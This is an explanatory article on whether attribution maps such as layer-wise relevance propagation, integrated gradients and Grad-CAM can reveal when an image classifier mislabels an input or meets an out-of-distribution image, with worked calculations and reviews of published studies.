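# Using attribution maps to detect when a vision network fails to recognise an input

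## Recognition failure and what a map might reveal about it

An image classifier, now usually a neural network, assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Failure detection means judging whether the label for a given picture is wrong, without knowing the right answer. The standard method uses the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives its own label. A smaller line of work instead uses attribution maps, which score each pixel or region of an image by its contribution to a chosen output of the network. Researchers developed these maps to show people why a network reached a decision. They can improve failure detection only if they contain information about failure that the network's confidence lacks.

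### From pixels to a label

An image enters the network as an array of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer but one yields a list of numbers, the features, written *x* below. From the features the final layer computes one raw score per class, the logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, write this last step as

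$$l = W^T x + b$$

where *W* holds one column of weights for each class and *b* one constant for each class. The logit for "bear" is high when the features line up with the bear column. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Raising the first logit from 4 to 6 raises its probability to 0.98. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) traces much unwarranted confidence to this fast growth of the exponential. In the paper's test, a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

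The network's probabilities sum to one over the listed classes whatever the image shows, so some class always gets the highest probability and there is no output for "none of these". Training does not usually correct this, because every training image belongs to a listed class. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that may confidently label a crab "clapping", although its training data contained nothing related to crabs.

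### Two ways to fail

Recognition failure covers both misclassifications and out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with only two labels, "ape" and "bear". Labelling a photograph of an ape "bear" is a misclassification, because the correct label was available. A photograph of a meerkat labelled "bear" is an out-of-distribution input, and neither label would have been correct. A picture of a house number is also out-of-distribution, and is even less like the training data.

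An unusual image need not lead to a failure. An ape of a breed missing from the training pictures may still be correctly classified as "ape". Jaeger and colleagues therefore object to grading detectors on whether they spot unusual images when the stated purpose is to catch wrong labels. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), a benchmark across many kinds of medical image, concluded that out-of-distribution detection is not a reliable proxy for detecting misclassification. One possible reason is that a misclassified ape may offer strong evidence for both the correct class and the predicted one, while a house number may offer only weak evidence for either. A map that exposes misclassified apes could well miss house numbers, so each kind of failure needs its own test.

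### The hypothesis

The map that matters most here comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score backwards through the network and shares it out among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, state the aim as a sum:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

Here *x* is the image, *f(x)* is the score for a class, and *R_d* is the relevance of pixel *d*, positive where the pixel counts as evidence for the class and negative where it counts against. In a handwritten 3, a good map marks the horizontal bar in the middle and also the gaps on the left, since strokes there would turn the digit into an 8 or a 9. A map shows where the evidence is but not how it contributes to the prediction. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin,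 Woodruff and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for medical images, lists this as the chief limit of attribution maps.

Using attribution maps to detect failure rests on the hypothesis that a network draws on a compact, class-typical set of pixels when it recognises an object, and does not when it fails to. This hypothesis combines two claims, one about compactness, which is a property of a single map, and one about typicality, which requires comparison with maps from images of the same class that the network got right.

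Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) provide some of the reasoning in favour in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They argue that a good map should be as sparse and non-random as possible, and point out that a random classifier will produce random maps. They also tracked one network as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that the quality of its maps rose with its accuracy. But this compares a better network with a worse one, while a failure detector has to compare two images within the same network, and a good network may also produce tidy maps for its mistakes.

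The comparisons between images that are easiest to find are anecdotal. *Cluster Paths* (2025) applied four attribution methods to four photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The maps mostly marked hair for the two correct predictions, and eyes, noses and mouths for the two wrong ones. The typicality claim predicts this pattern, but the sample is tiny and the researchers judged it by eye. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of maps for detectors of machine-made pictures, warns that a reader who sees only a few maps cannot tell an informative map from one that reflects a spatial prior, a tendency to mark the same part of every picture.

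A recognition failure may also produce a nearly empty map instead of a scattered one. *Fibres of Failure* (2018) examined noisy images of the digit 5 and mapped the inputs to individual neurons that normally respond to a 5. In the groups of images that the network rarely read correctly, those maps were very often blank. A score that rewards only sparseness would rate a blank map as a success.

Samek and colleagues themselves give reasons for doubt. In a cluttered scene, the evidence for a class may be spread across almost the whole image, so a correct label can come with a diffuse map. A network can also label an image correctly without seeing the typical parts of the object. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles on average, but when something hides them, the network can still label the picture correctly using other parts or a nearby cyclist.

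### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Researchers test these ideas by treating failure detection as a yes/no problem. Each image has a true failure label, which is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. An image of an unlisted class is always labelled 1, because any answer the network gives is wrong. The detector computes a failure score for each image and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Jaeger and colleagues instead use a confidence score and flag the image if the score falls below a threshold.

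*FastRM* (2024) reports an example that uses maps from a model that generates text about images. The score was the entropy of the model's relevancy map, which rises as relevance spreads out. The model was right on 84% of answers scoring below a threshold and 59% of those above it. The threshold put 37% of cases in the higher group. If that share also held for the images in the test, flagging the higher group would catch about six in ten wrong answers, but about six in ten flags would be false alarms on correct answers. This weakly supports the compactness claim, but the percentages don't show whether the model's own confidence would have flagged the same answers.

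For a classifier, that confidence is usually the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the network gives its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and it performed best overall in the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues. The failure score is one minus this probability. It can work even though the probabilities tend to be too high, because a detector only needs to rank the images correctly. The maximum softmax probability depends entirely on the gaps between the top logit and the others, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that these gaps are generally wider for familiar images than for out-of-distribution ones.

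Failure detectors are awkward to compare at a single threshold, because moving the threshold trades missed failures against false alarms. Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

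| Image | Network's answer | Maximum softmax probability | Failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B | wrong | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| C | right | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| D | right | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| E | right | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Two failures and three successes make six pairs. Image A scores above C, D and E, and image B scores above E only, so four pairs are correctly ordered. (A tie would count as half.) The AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.20, the detector flags A and C, so it catches failure A, misses failure B and raises a false alarm on C.

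The AUROC falls short of 1 only because of image B, the confident mistake. If a map-based score moved B above C and D and left the other images in their order, the AUROC would rise to 1. If it only found A again, it would add nothing, however high its own AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when failures are much rarer than successes, as they are in a good classifier.

### What the map could add

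The map and the confidence come from the same network and the same image, so the map adds no outside evidence. But the softmax output greatly reduces what the network computed, and Wang and colleagues identify two places where information is lost. The first is the step from features to logits. Any part of the feature vector at right angles to every class's column of weights has no effect on the logits. Earlier researchers, whom they cite, exploited this by altering images drastically while changing the features only in such directions. The resulting images resembled nothing in the training data, but the network's confidence stayed high.

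The softmax causes the second loss by removing the overall level of the logits. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. The overall level has some use, because *Revisiting Logit Distributions* also found that the top logit is higher for familiar images.

A map depends on how the network built up a logit, so two images with identical logits can have different maps. For example, a logit of 4 for an image with four regions could come from contributions of 4, 0, 0 and 0, or from contributions of 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first map is compact and the second is diffuse, but the softmax output is the same if the other logits also match. Under LRP the contributions should sum to the logit in either case, so any information a map provides beyond the logit must be in how the contributions are arranged across the image.

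Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) come close to testing compactness directly in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, although they use sets of pixels rather than attribution maps. For each image, they look for a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, prevents any small change to the other pixels from altering the label. No pixel in the set is superfluous. On a small network for handwritten digits, with images of 784 pixels, the set averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong.

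The gap is large and in the predicted direction, but part of it may reflect what softmax confidence already measures. When the top two logits are close, a small change can flip the label, so we would expect the network to need more pixels to keep the label fixed, and the softmax score already reflects that closeness. Wu and colleagues describe set size as competitive with maximum softmax probability for detecting misclassified images. It did better than the softmax score on out-of-distribution images, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98 when they gave a digit classifier photographs of objects and of traffic signs, though these are very unlike digits. Set size also varies with the kind of image. On digits altered to mislead the network, even correct answers needed 466 pixels on average, more than wrong answers on clean digits. A threshold chosen on clean images would therefore flag most of these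 correct answers if their sizes cluster near the average.

### Why it may add nothing

A map's arrangement need not differ between right and wrong answers. The map shows the evidence for the network's answer, and that evidence can be strong and orderly even when the answer is wrong. Samek and colleagues stress that a map always represents the classifier's view and need not match human intuition or even highlight the object.

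A classifier can also be right for a bad reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compared relevance maps across a whole dataset to find suspicious prediction strategies. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. If a classifier relies on the same irrelevant cue throughout a class, a typical map for that class will show that cue.

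The opposite case is harder to detect. Suppose the ape in the earlier example sits in shadow, and its dark, rounded head produces the same features as a bear's. Because the features match, the relevance for "bear" falls on a compact patch of fur, as it does in photographs of real bears, and the probability for "bear" is high. This is image B in the table, and neither the confidence nor the map would reveal the mistake.

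## Computing the map and choosing which class it explains

The same network and image can produce many different attribution maps, depending on the attribution method and the target class, which is the class whose score the method divides across the image. A mistake by the network may be visible in some of these maps but not in others.

### Passing relevance backwards

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass. Neuron *i* contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron *j* in the next layer, its activation times the weight of the connection. With a bias $b_j$, a constant learned in training, neuron *j* outputs:

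$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, start the backward pass by setting the relevance of the target class to its logit and that of every other output neuron to zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in the layer below, with more going to those that contributed more. Each neuron in that layer adds up the relevance it receives, and the procedure repeats down to the pixels. A pixel in a colour image has three values, so adding their relevances gives one number per pixel.

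The simplest rule shares out relevance in strict proportion to the contributions. It becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant ε that pushes the denominator away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j$$

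The alpha-beta rule instead shares out relevance separately among the positive contributions, $z^+$, and the negative ones, $z^-$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Samek and colleagues use α = 2 and β = −1 in their 2015 comparison of maps. Some later papers put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, so the same rule appears there as α = 2, β = 1.

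Some layers do not compute a weighted sum. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and LRP sends all the relevance back to the neuron that supplied that value. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, can be merged into a neighbouring layer before the backward pass, so it needs no rule of its own.

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a later practice that combines several. It applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layers near the output, alpha-beta to the convolutional layers below them, and often a "flat" rule near the pixels, which shares relevance equally among a neuron's inputs. The paper compares the two approaches on a photograph of a cat and a dog. With alpha-beta everywhere, the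 maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" marked much the same areas, while the maps from combined rules picked out features specific to each class. Uniform alpha-beta maps can also be insensitive to the network's later layers, and a failure score computed from them would hardly depend on which label the network chose.

### One neuron under several rules

A single neuron shows the effect of the rule. Suppose it has no bias, a relevance of 3, and three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −1. Under the epsilon rule with ε close to zero, the inputs receive 3, 1 and −1. Under alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = −1, the first input supplies three quarters of the positive contributions and receives 2 × 3/4 × 3 = 4.5. The second receives 2 × 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. The third supplies all of the negative contributions and receives −1 × 1 × 3 = −3.

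| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε near 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |

Three of the four maps sum to 3, but they differ in shape. A simple compactness score is the share of total absolute relevance that falls on the strongest input. This score is 0.60 under either version of the epsilon rule, 0.50 under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, and 0.75 with α = 1. A compactness threshold that works for one rule may therefore fail for another.

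The rules also treat conflicting evidence differently. Suppose a second neuron has inputs that contribute 30, 10 and −37. The sum is again 3, but the evidence for and against is almost balanced. With ε near zero, the epsilon rule gives 30, 10 and −37, which shows the conflict. Alpha-beta with α = 2 gives 4.5, 1.5 and −3, exactly as for the first neuron, because it uses only the proportions within each sign. If failures tend to involve conflicting evidence, alpha-beta would hide part of the signal.

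The plain proportional rule keeps conflicting contributions, but its maps become noisy for deep functions, so Samek, Arras and colleagues advise using it only for simple ones, such as the very top layers of a network. A larger ε suppresses some of the noise by shrinking the relevance of neurons whose contributions are weak or contradictory, but the contradictory contributions may be what a failure detector needs.

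### What conservation leaves open

A rule conserves relevance if the total stays the same from one layer to the next, so that the pixel relevances sum to the starting relevance. In the table, only ε = 1 breaks conservation, because ε absorbs a quarter of the relevance. Biases also absorb relevance. If the first neuron had a bias of 1, its output would be 4. Given a relevance of 4, the plain proportional rule would assign 1 to the bias and leave 3 for the inputs. Conservation is therefore often approximate in real networks.

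Under exact conservation, the map's total relevance equals the starting relevance, so it can be known without computing the map. Any new information must therefore be in how the relevance is distributed. Some implementations start from the softmax probability of the predicted class, which makes the total the standard confidence score. Under approximate conservation, the total also depends on how much relevance the biases and ε absorb. This amount varies between images, but the hypothesis of compact, typical evidence doesn't predict how it should change when the network fails.

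One simple feature of the distribution is the balance between positive and negative relevance. A map with 6 units of positive relevance and 3 of negative has the same total as a map with 3 positive and no negative. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) proves limits on positive and negative relevance under the alpha-beta rule. If the rule ignores negative contributions, a starting relevance of 1 never sums to more than 1 at any layer. If it includes them, with α = 2 and β = −1, positive relevance after *t* layers can reach $2^{2t-1}$ times the starting relevance, which is 2 after one layer and 512 after five. Real maps may stay far below these worst cases. But the balance can depend on the rule and the depth of the network as well as the image, so comparisons between images should use the same rule and network depth.

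### Maps from gradients

A gradient map measures how much the target score would change if a pixel changed slightly. One backward pass gives this derivative for every pixel at full resolution. Samek and colleagues describe the common practice of combining the derivatives for the three colour channels into a single magnitude, which loses the sign. Even with its sign, the gradient shows only what would make a car look more like a car, whereas LRP shows what made the network see one. In a linear model the gradient is the weight, so it is the same for every image, whether or not the feature is present. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value makes the map depend on the image. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, this product is identical to LRP with the plain proportional rule throughout a ReLU network, where neurons replace negative totals with zero. Gradients in deep networks are also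 noisy, which makes a map look diffuse whether the network is right or wrong.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image *x′*, often a black one, to the actual image *x*:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + s(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, ds$$

Averaging the gradient along the path helps where a score has levelled off. Suppose the score rises one for one with a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel raised the score. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half, so the pixel receives 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full rise. The method keeps the sign and the resolution. Its values sum to the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline, so the total can again be computed without a map. Each step along the path requires another backward pass, and the result depends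 on the choice of baseline.

Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids, called channels. It averages the gradient of the target score over each channel to get a weight, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, find that Grad-CAM's maps change with the target class but lack spatial detail. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A score based on Grad-CAM cannot measure compactness below that size, and it cannot use negative evidence, which Grad-CAM discards. However, the method takes little compute, because the backward pass stops at the late layer.

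### Residual networks and vision transformers

The LRP rules above assume that each layer feeds only the next. A residual network, or ResNet, also has skip connections, which carry activations around a block of layers and add them to the block's output. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, split the relevance at each addition. If $h_s$ arrives through the skip connection and $h_m$ through the block, the skip connection receives

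$$R_s = R\,\frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}$$

and the block receives the rest. With $h_s$ = 3, $h_m$ = −1 and a relevance of 2, the skip connection gets 1.5 and the block gets 0.5. The split conserves the total, but it gives the block positive relevance even though the block lowered the output. Some evidence of conflict disappears at every such addition.

Otsuki and colleagues start from the class probability. On 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the pixel relevances summed to that probability. They then round the relevances to a few levels, because the raw maps concentrated too heavily on irrelevant regions. In a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of relevance, the finished maps scored 54.5, against 37.1 for Grad-CAM, 1.1 for ordinary LRP and −1.1 for integrated gradients. Much of the gain may come from the rounding, which raised the score from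 37.6 to 51.0 in a simpler version of the method. Rounding also changes how spread out a map looks, so a compactness score would partly measure the rounding. Labelling an image took about 4.7 milliseconds, and labelling it with a map took 40.7.

Vision transformers need larger changes. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Their attention layers compute a "value" from each token and replace every token with a weighted average of these values. The weights come from a softmax over products of tokens. Layer normalisation rescales each token by its own mean and variance. In both operations the multipliers depend on the image, which breaks conservation.

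*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes two remedies. One keeps the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed from the forward pass and sends relevance only through the value vectors. The map then shows what the network took from each patch but not why it gave that patch a high weight. The other, AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the softmax and the products that feed into it. Ordinary gradients are a poor substitute for either method. Using them for the whole attention block lowered the paper's own localisation score from 0.71 to 0.62.

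Newer transformers also merge patches, restrict attention to small windows or replace the softmax. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) sort the operations in these networks into four types and give each type its own rule for conserving relevance. The types are linear maps, products of two image-dependent quantities, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements. When they applied AttnLRP to five such networks and used gradients for the operations it has no rule for, relevance either collapsed to zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The collapse happens because doubling all the inputs to a normalisation leaves its output unchanged, so the products of gradient and input must sum to zero.

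The faulty maps still peaked on the object, so ordinary localisation tests did not expose the problem. Comparing a map's sum with the logit would expose it and takes little compute. Grad-CAM fails more visibly on EfficientViT, a transformer whose attention leaves no final spatial grid to weight. On that model, the Grad-CAM map's highest point landed on the object less often than a random point would.

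### Which class to explain

The map usually explains the predicted class, which is always available, and shows the evidence for the label being checked. It can also explain the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. For the shadowed ape that the network labelled "bear", a map of the runner-up might show evidence for "ape" that the evidence for "bear" outweighed.

The runner-up class's map is useful only if it differs from the top class's map. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) computed maps for the runner-up on ImageNet, masked a small patch around each map's highest point and measured the runner-up's probability again. With ordinary LRP the probability rose, as it did when they masked a random patch. They infer that the highest point of the runner-up's map lay on the top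 class's object.

A contrast between two classes removes what their maps share. LRP shares out relevance in fixed proportions once the forward pass is complete, so subtracting one map from another is equivalent to a single backward pass with positive relevance at one class and negative at the other. If both maps start from their logits and conserve relevance, the contrast sums to the gap between the logits. For logits of 4 and 2 it sums to 2. Softmax confidence already depends on such gaps, so the contrast can add something only through its arrangement. (A map of one class has a further weakness, since adding a constant to every logit can change it while leaving the probabilities alone.)

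Other methods contrast the target with all the remaining classes. In contrastive LRP, which Iwana and colleagues use as a baseline, the target class *t* starts with its logit $z_t$ and each of the other *N* − 1 classes starts with $-z_t/(N-1)$. Their own method, softmax-gradient LRP, sets the penalties by probability:

$$R_t = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\, p_n \quad (n \neq t)$$

In the earlier example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1 and probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, contrastive LRP starts with 4, −2 and −2. Softmax-gradient LRP starts with 0.132, −0.096 and −0.035, so it penalises the class with the second-highest logit more than the third. Each set sums to zero, apart from rounding, so the total of the signed map would carry no information about the image. Both methods finish by setting negative pixel relevances to zero.

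The relevances in a softmax-gradient map shrink as the network becomes more confident. For example, if the top logit rises from 4 to 6, the top probability rises to 0.98 and the starting relevance falls from 0.132 to 0.024. A failure score based on the raw relevances would therefore partly measure softmax confidence, and could appear to work for that reason alone. Dividing each map by its largest value removes this effect.

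Gur and colleagues tested whether the choice of class matters by removing pixels from least to most relevant and tracking the accuracy of VGG-19, an older convolutional network. They ranked the pixels once using maps for the predicted class and once using maps for the true class. Higher accuracy during removal indicates a better map.

| Method | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10.4 | 10.5 |
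| LRP | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| LRP, alpha-beta | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| Contrastive LRP | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 29.9 | 32.4 |

When the network labels an image correctly, the predicted class is the true class and the two maps are identical, so any difference between the columns comes from misclassified images. Neither version of ordinary LRP shows a difference, which suggests that its maps for the wrong label and the right one were nearly interchangeable. This is a problem for a detector that relies on such maps to reveal a wrong label. The contrastive methods and Grad-CAM do respond to the class, though the changes are small.

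Mapping every class would give the most information, but computation time grows with the number of classes. At the speed Otsuki and colleagues report, each map takes about 36 milliseconds, so mapping all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take about 36 seconds per image, and mapping ten would take about a third of a second. Unlikely classes also tend to have low logits, which can be negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that when the logit is negative, alpha-beta may reverse the sign of the whole map, so that evidence for a class looks like evidence against it.

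Many studies explain the true class instead. Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest this as an option when a prediction is wrong, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues did it for every image, regardless of the prediction. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know how the image affected the network's score for the correct class. A failure detector in use does not have the true label, and if it did, it could compare that label with the prediction and would not need a map. An out-of-distribution image may not belong to any of the network's classes.

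Explaining the true class can also make a detector look better than it is. When the network is right, the map explains the class with the highest logit. When it is wrong, the map explains a class with a lower logit, so under conservation its relevances have a smaller sum. A detector trained on such maps could use this difference without learning anything about how the evidence is arranged. Detectors from studies that explain the true class therefore cannot be deployed as they stand, and the results need repeating with a class the network supplies.

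## How maps differ between classes and between right and wrong predictions

A failure detector needs a number for each image, so researchers must first measure the shape of each map. Some measures describe how compact a map is, and others describe how far it departs from the typical map of its class. Researchers can use these measures to test the two claims in the hypothesis, although many published comparisons rely on inspecting maps by eye instead.

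### Measuring the shape of a map

The usual measure of compactness is entropy. It starts from each region's share of the total absolute relevance, $p_d$:

$$p_d = \frac{|R_d|}{\sum_{d'} |R_{d'}|}, \qquad H = -\sum_d p_d \log_2 p_d$$

A map with four regions and shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of about 0.85 bits. The large share contributes 0.20 bits and the small ones contribute 0.22 each. Four equal shares give 2 bits, the maximum for four regions.

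A simpler measure is the share of relevance that falls on the strongest pixels, for example the top 1%. A cruder one is the map's file size in bytes when saved as a compressed image. Its advantage is that it depends on where the pixels are. Shuffling them leaves the entropy and the top share unchanged but usually makes the file larger, because it breaks up smooth areas, which compress well.

The ratio of negative to positive relevance measures how much evidence counted against the target class relative to the evidence for it. A map's typicality can be measured as its distance from a reference, usually the average map of images that the network correctly gave the same label. This average has to be computed in advance on labelled data. The distance can be the sum of the absolute differences between the map and the average in each region.

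The table compares four maps, assuming that the class average is 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05.

| Relevance of the four regions | Entropy (bits) | Strongest region's share | Negative ÷ positive | Distance from class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.85, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

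The second map is as compact as the first but marks a different place, so only the distance distinguishes them. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that real maps can also get similar concentration scores when one concentrates on the object and the other on a few noise pixels. The paper also found that its concentration measures disagreed about which attribution methods gave the most concentrated maps.

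Some disagreement can arise because "entropy" has more than one meaning. That paper computes a histogram entropy, which treats the map as a greyscale picture and measures how varied its grey levels are. The map with four equal regions has only one grey level, so its histogram entropy is 0 bits. The compact map has one bright region and three equally dark ones, which gives 0.81 bits. The two kinds of entropy therefore rank these maps in opposite orders.

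A map's resolution also affects its entropy. A map of 224 by 224 pixels can have an entropy of up to 15.6 bits, but a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid can have at most 5.6. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compared CLIP, a network that matches images with text, with versions trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs. It measured entropy and the Gini index, another measure of concentration, after averaging neighbouring pixels at several scales. The measures changed more with scale in the resistant versions, so a comparison at one resolution might not hold at another.

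### One image explained for two classes

Gur and colleagues' comparison suggested that ordinary LRP maps barely change with the target class. Two other studies compared the maps directly. One, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), used VGG16, a close relative of VGG-19, to classify ImageNet photographs and made four LRP maps for each. Three maps explained the three most probable classes, and the fourth explained ten classes picked at random from the hundred most probable. The four maps for each photograph were almost identical.

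*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compared the maps for the top two classes on 50 photographs by correlating their pixel rankings. The rankings were almost the same for both classes under every LRP rule tested except the plain proportional rule. With the other rules, the target class affects only the first step down from the output layer, and the image determines how relevance is divided after that.

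The plain proportional rule responds to the class, but its maps are poor. Half the relevance was negative, with signs alternating from pixel to pixel, and the biases absorbed 92% of the output score. In a test that alters pixels in order of relevance, the map did barely better than a random one.

The overlap between the two classes' maps suggests that a network can find the right object but misclassify it. No measure of compactness or location can catch this failure, because both classes' maps mark the object. *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which a skin-cancer diagnosis was wrong but the Grad-CAM map concentrated on the lesion, as a doctor would expect for a correct diagnosis.

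The average entropy of attribution maps can vary between classes even when the network is always right, because different objects, such as bicycles and balls, cover an image differently. A detector that doesn't account for these differences can flag correct predictions as failures.

### LRP maps and the network's confidence

Few studies have directly tested LRP maps as a form of self-assessment. The CIFAR-10 result from Samek and colleagues could help an operator notice that a network has deteriorated overall, but not identify which images it gets wrong.

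*Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* comes closer, because it compares LRP maps of individual brain scans. Scans with high classification scores usually had more pronounced and less diffuse maps than scans with lower scores. This fits the compactness claim, but it links the map's shape to a score the detector already has. Scale may also explain part of the effect. Under conservation, a higher starting score puts more relevance into the map, so the map looks more pronounced even if the relevance is distributed the same way.

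Negative relevance can also be normal in maps of correct predictions. The study shows maps of the four correctly diagnosed patients with the highest scores. All four maps had strong positive relevance around the rear of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, but some regions near the front had negative relevance, including areas with lesions. The study discusses only two individual maps of misclassified patients.

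*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a similar overlap with confidence in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that classified brain tumours. The researchers made maps with Grad-CAM for the ResNet and from attention weights for the transformer. When either network was wrong, its map tended to scatter across the image or fall outside the lesion. The researchers also ran each network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measured the entropy of the resulting predictions. The cases with scattered maps were the same ones that had high predictive entropy, which the system was already setting aside for a doctor. The paper describes this pattern but does not count how often it occurred. If this pattern holds, the compactness claim is right for these networks, but a map-based detector would mostly find failures that the system already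 catches.

Entropy also had mixed results in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026). The researchers revealed each image to a network piece by piece, starting with the parts that received the most attention, and counted the steps until the network labelled it correctly. Images with higher attention entropy needed slightly more steps, but some with diffuse maps were labelled correctly within a few steps and some with compact maps were not. The researchers had expected entropy to predict the number of steps reliably, but concluded that it did not. Every image that the network never labelled correctly had an entropy of at least 6.0, so very compact maps might help to rule out failure even if diffuse ones cannot confirm it. However, an attention map shows how the network weighted the patches, which may not match their relevance to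 the label.

### Comparisons based on a few pictures

Most of the evidence that maps look different when the network is wrong comes from a few examples. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained a network with 24 hidden neurons to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. For a correctly labelled 4, the map marked the vertical stem and the horizontal bar. For a 4 that the network labelled 9, the map gave little weight to the bar and instead marked the upper stem and the empty space beside it. Kumar calls this a "smoking gun" for misclassification, but the finding is based on one misclassified digit.

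Kumar compares the map of a 4 mislabelled as a 9 with the map of a correctly labelled 4, which requires knowing the true class. A detector would have only the predicted label, 9, so it would have to compare the map with those of real 9s. The maps of correctly labelled 9s marked the top loop and the long stem, and Kumar notes that the features behind the mistake are also present in a 9. The mislabelled 4's map might therefore look fairly typical of a 9.

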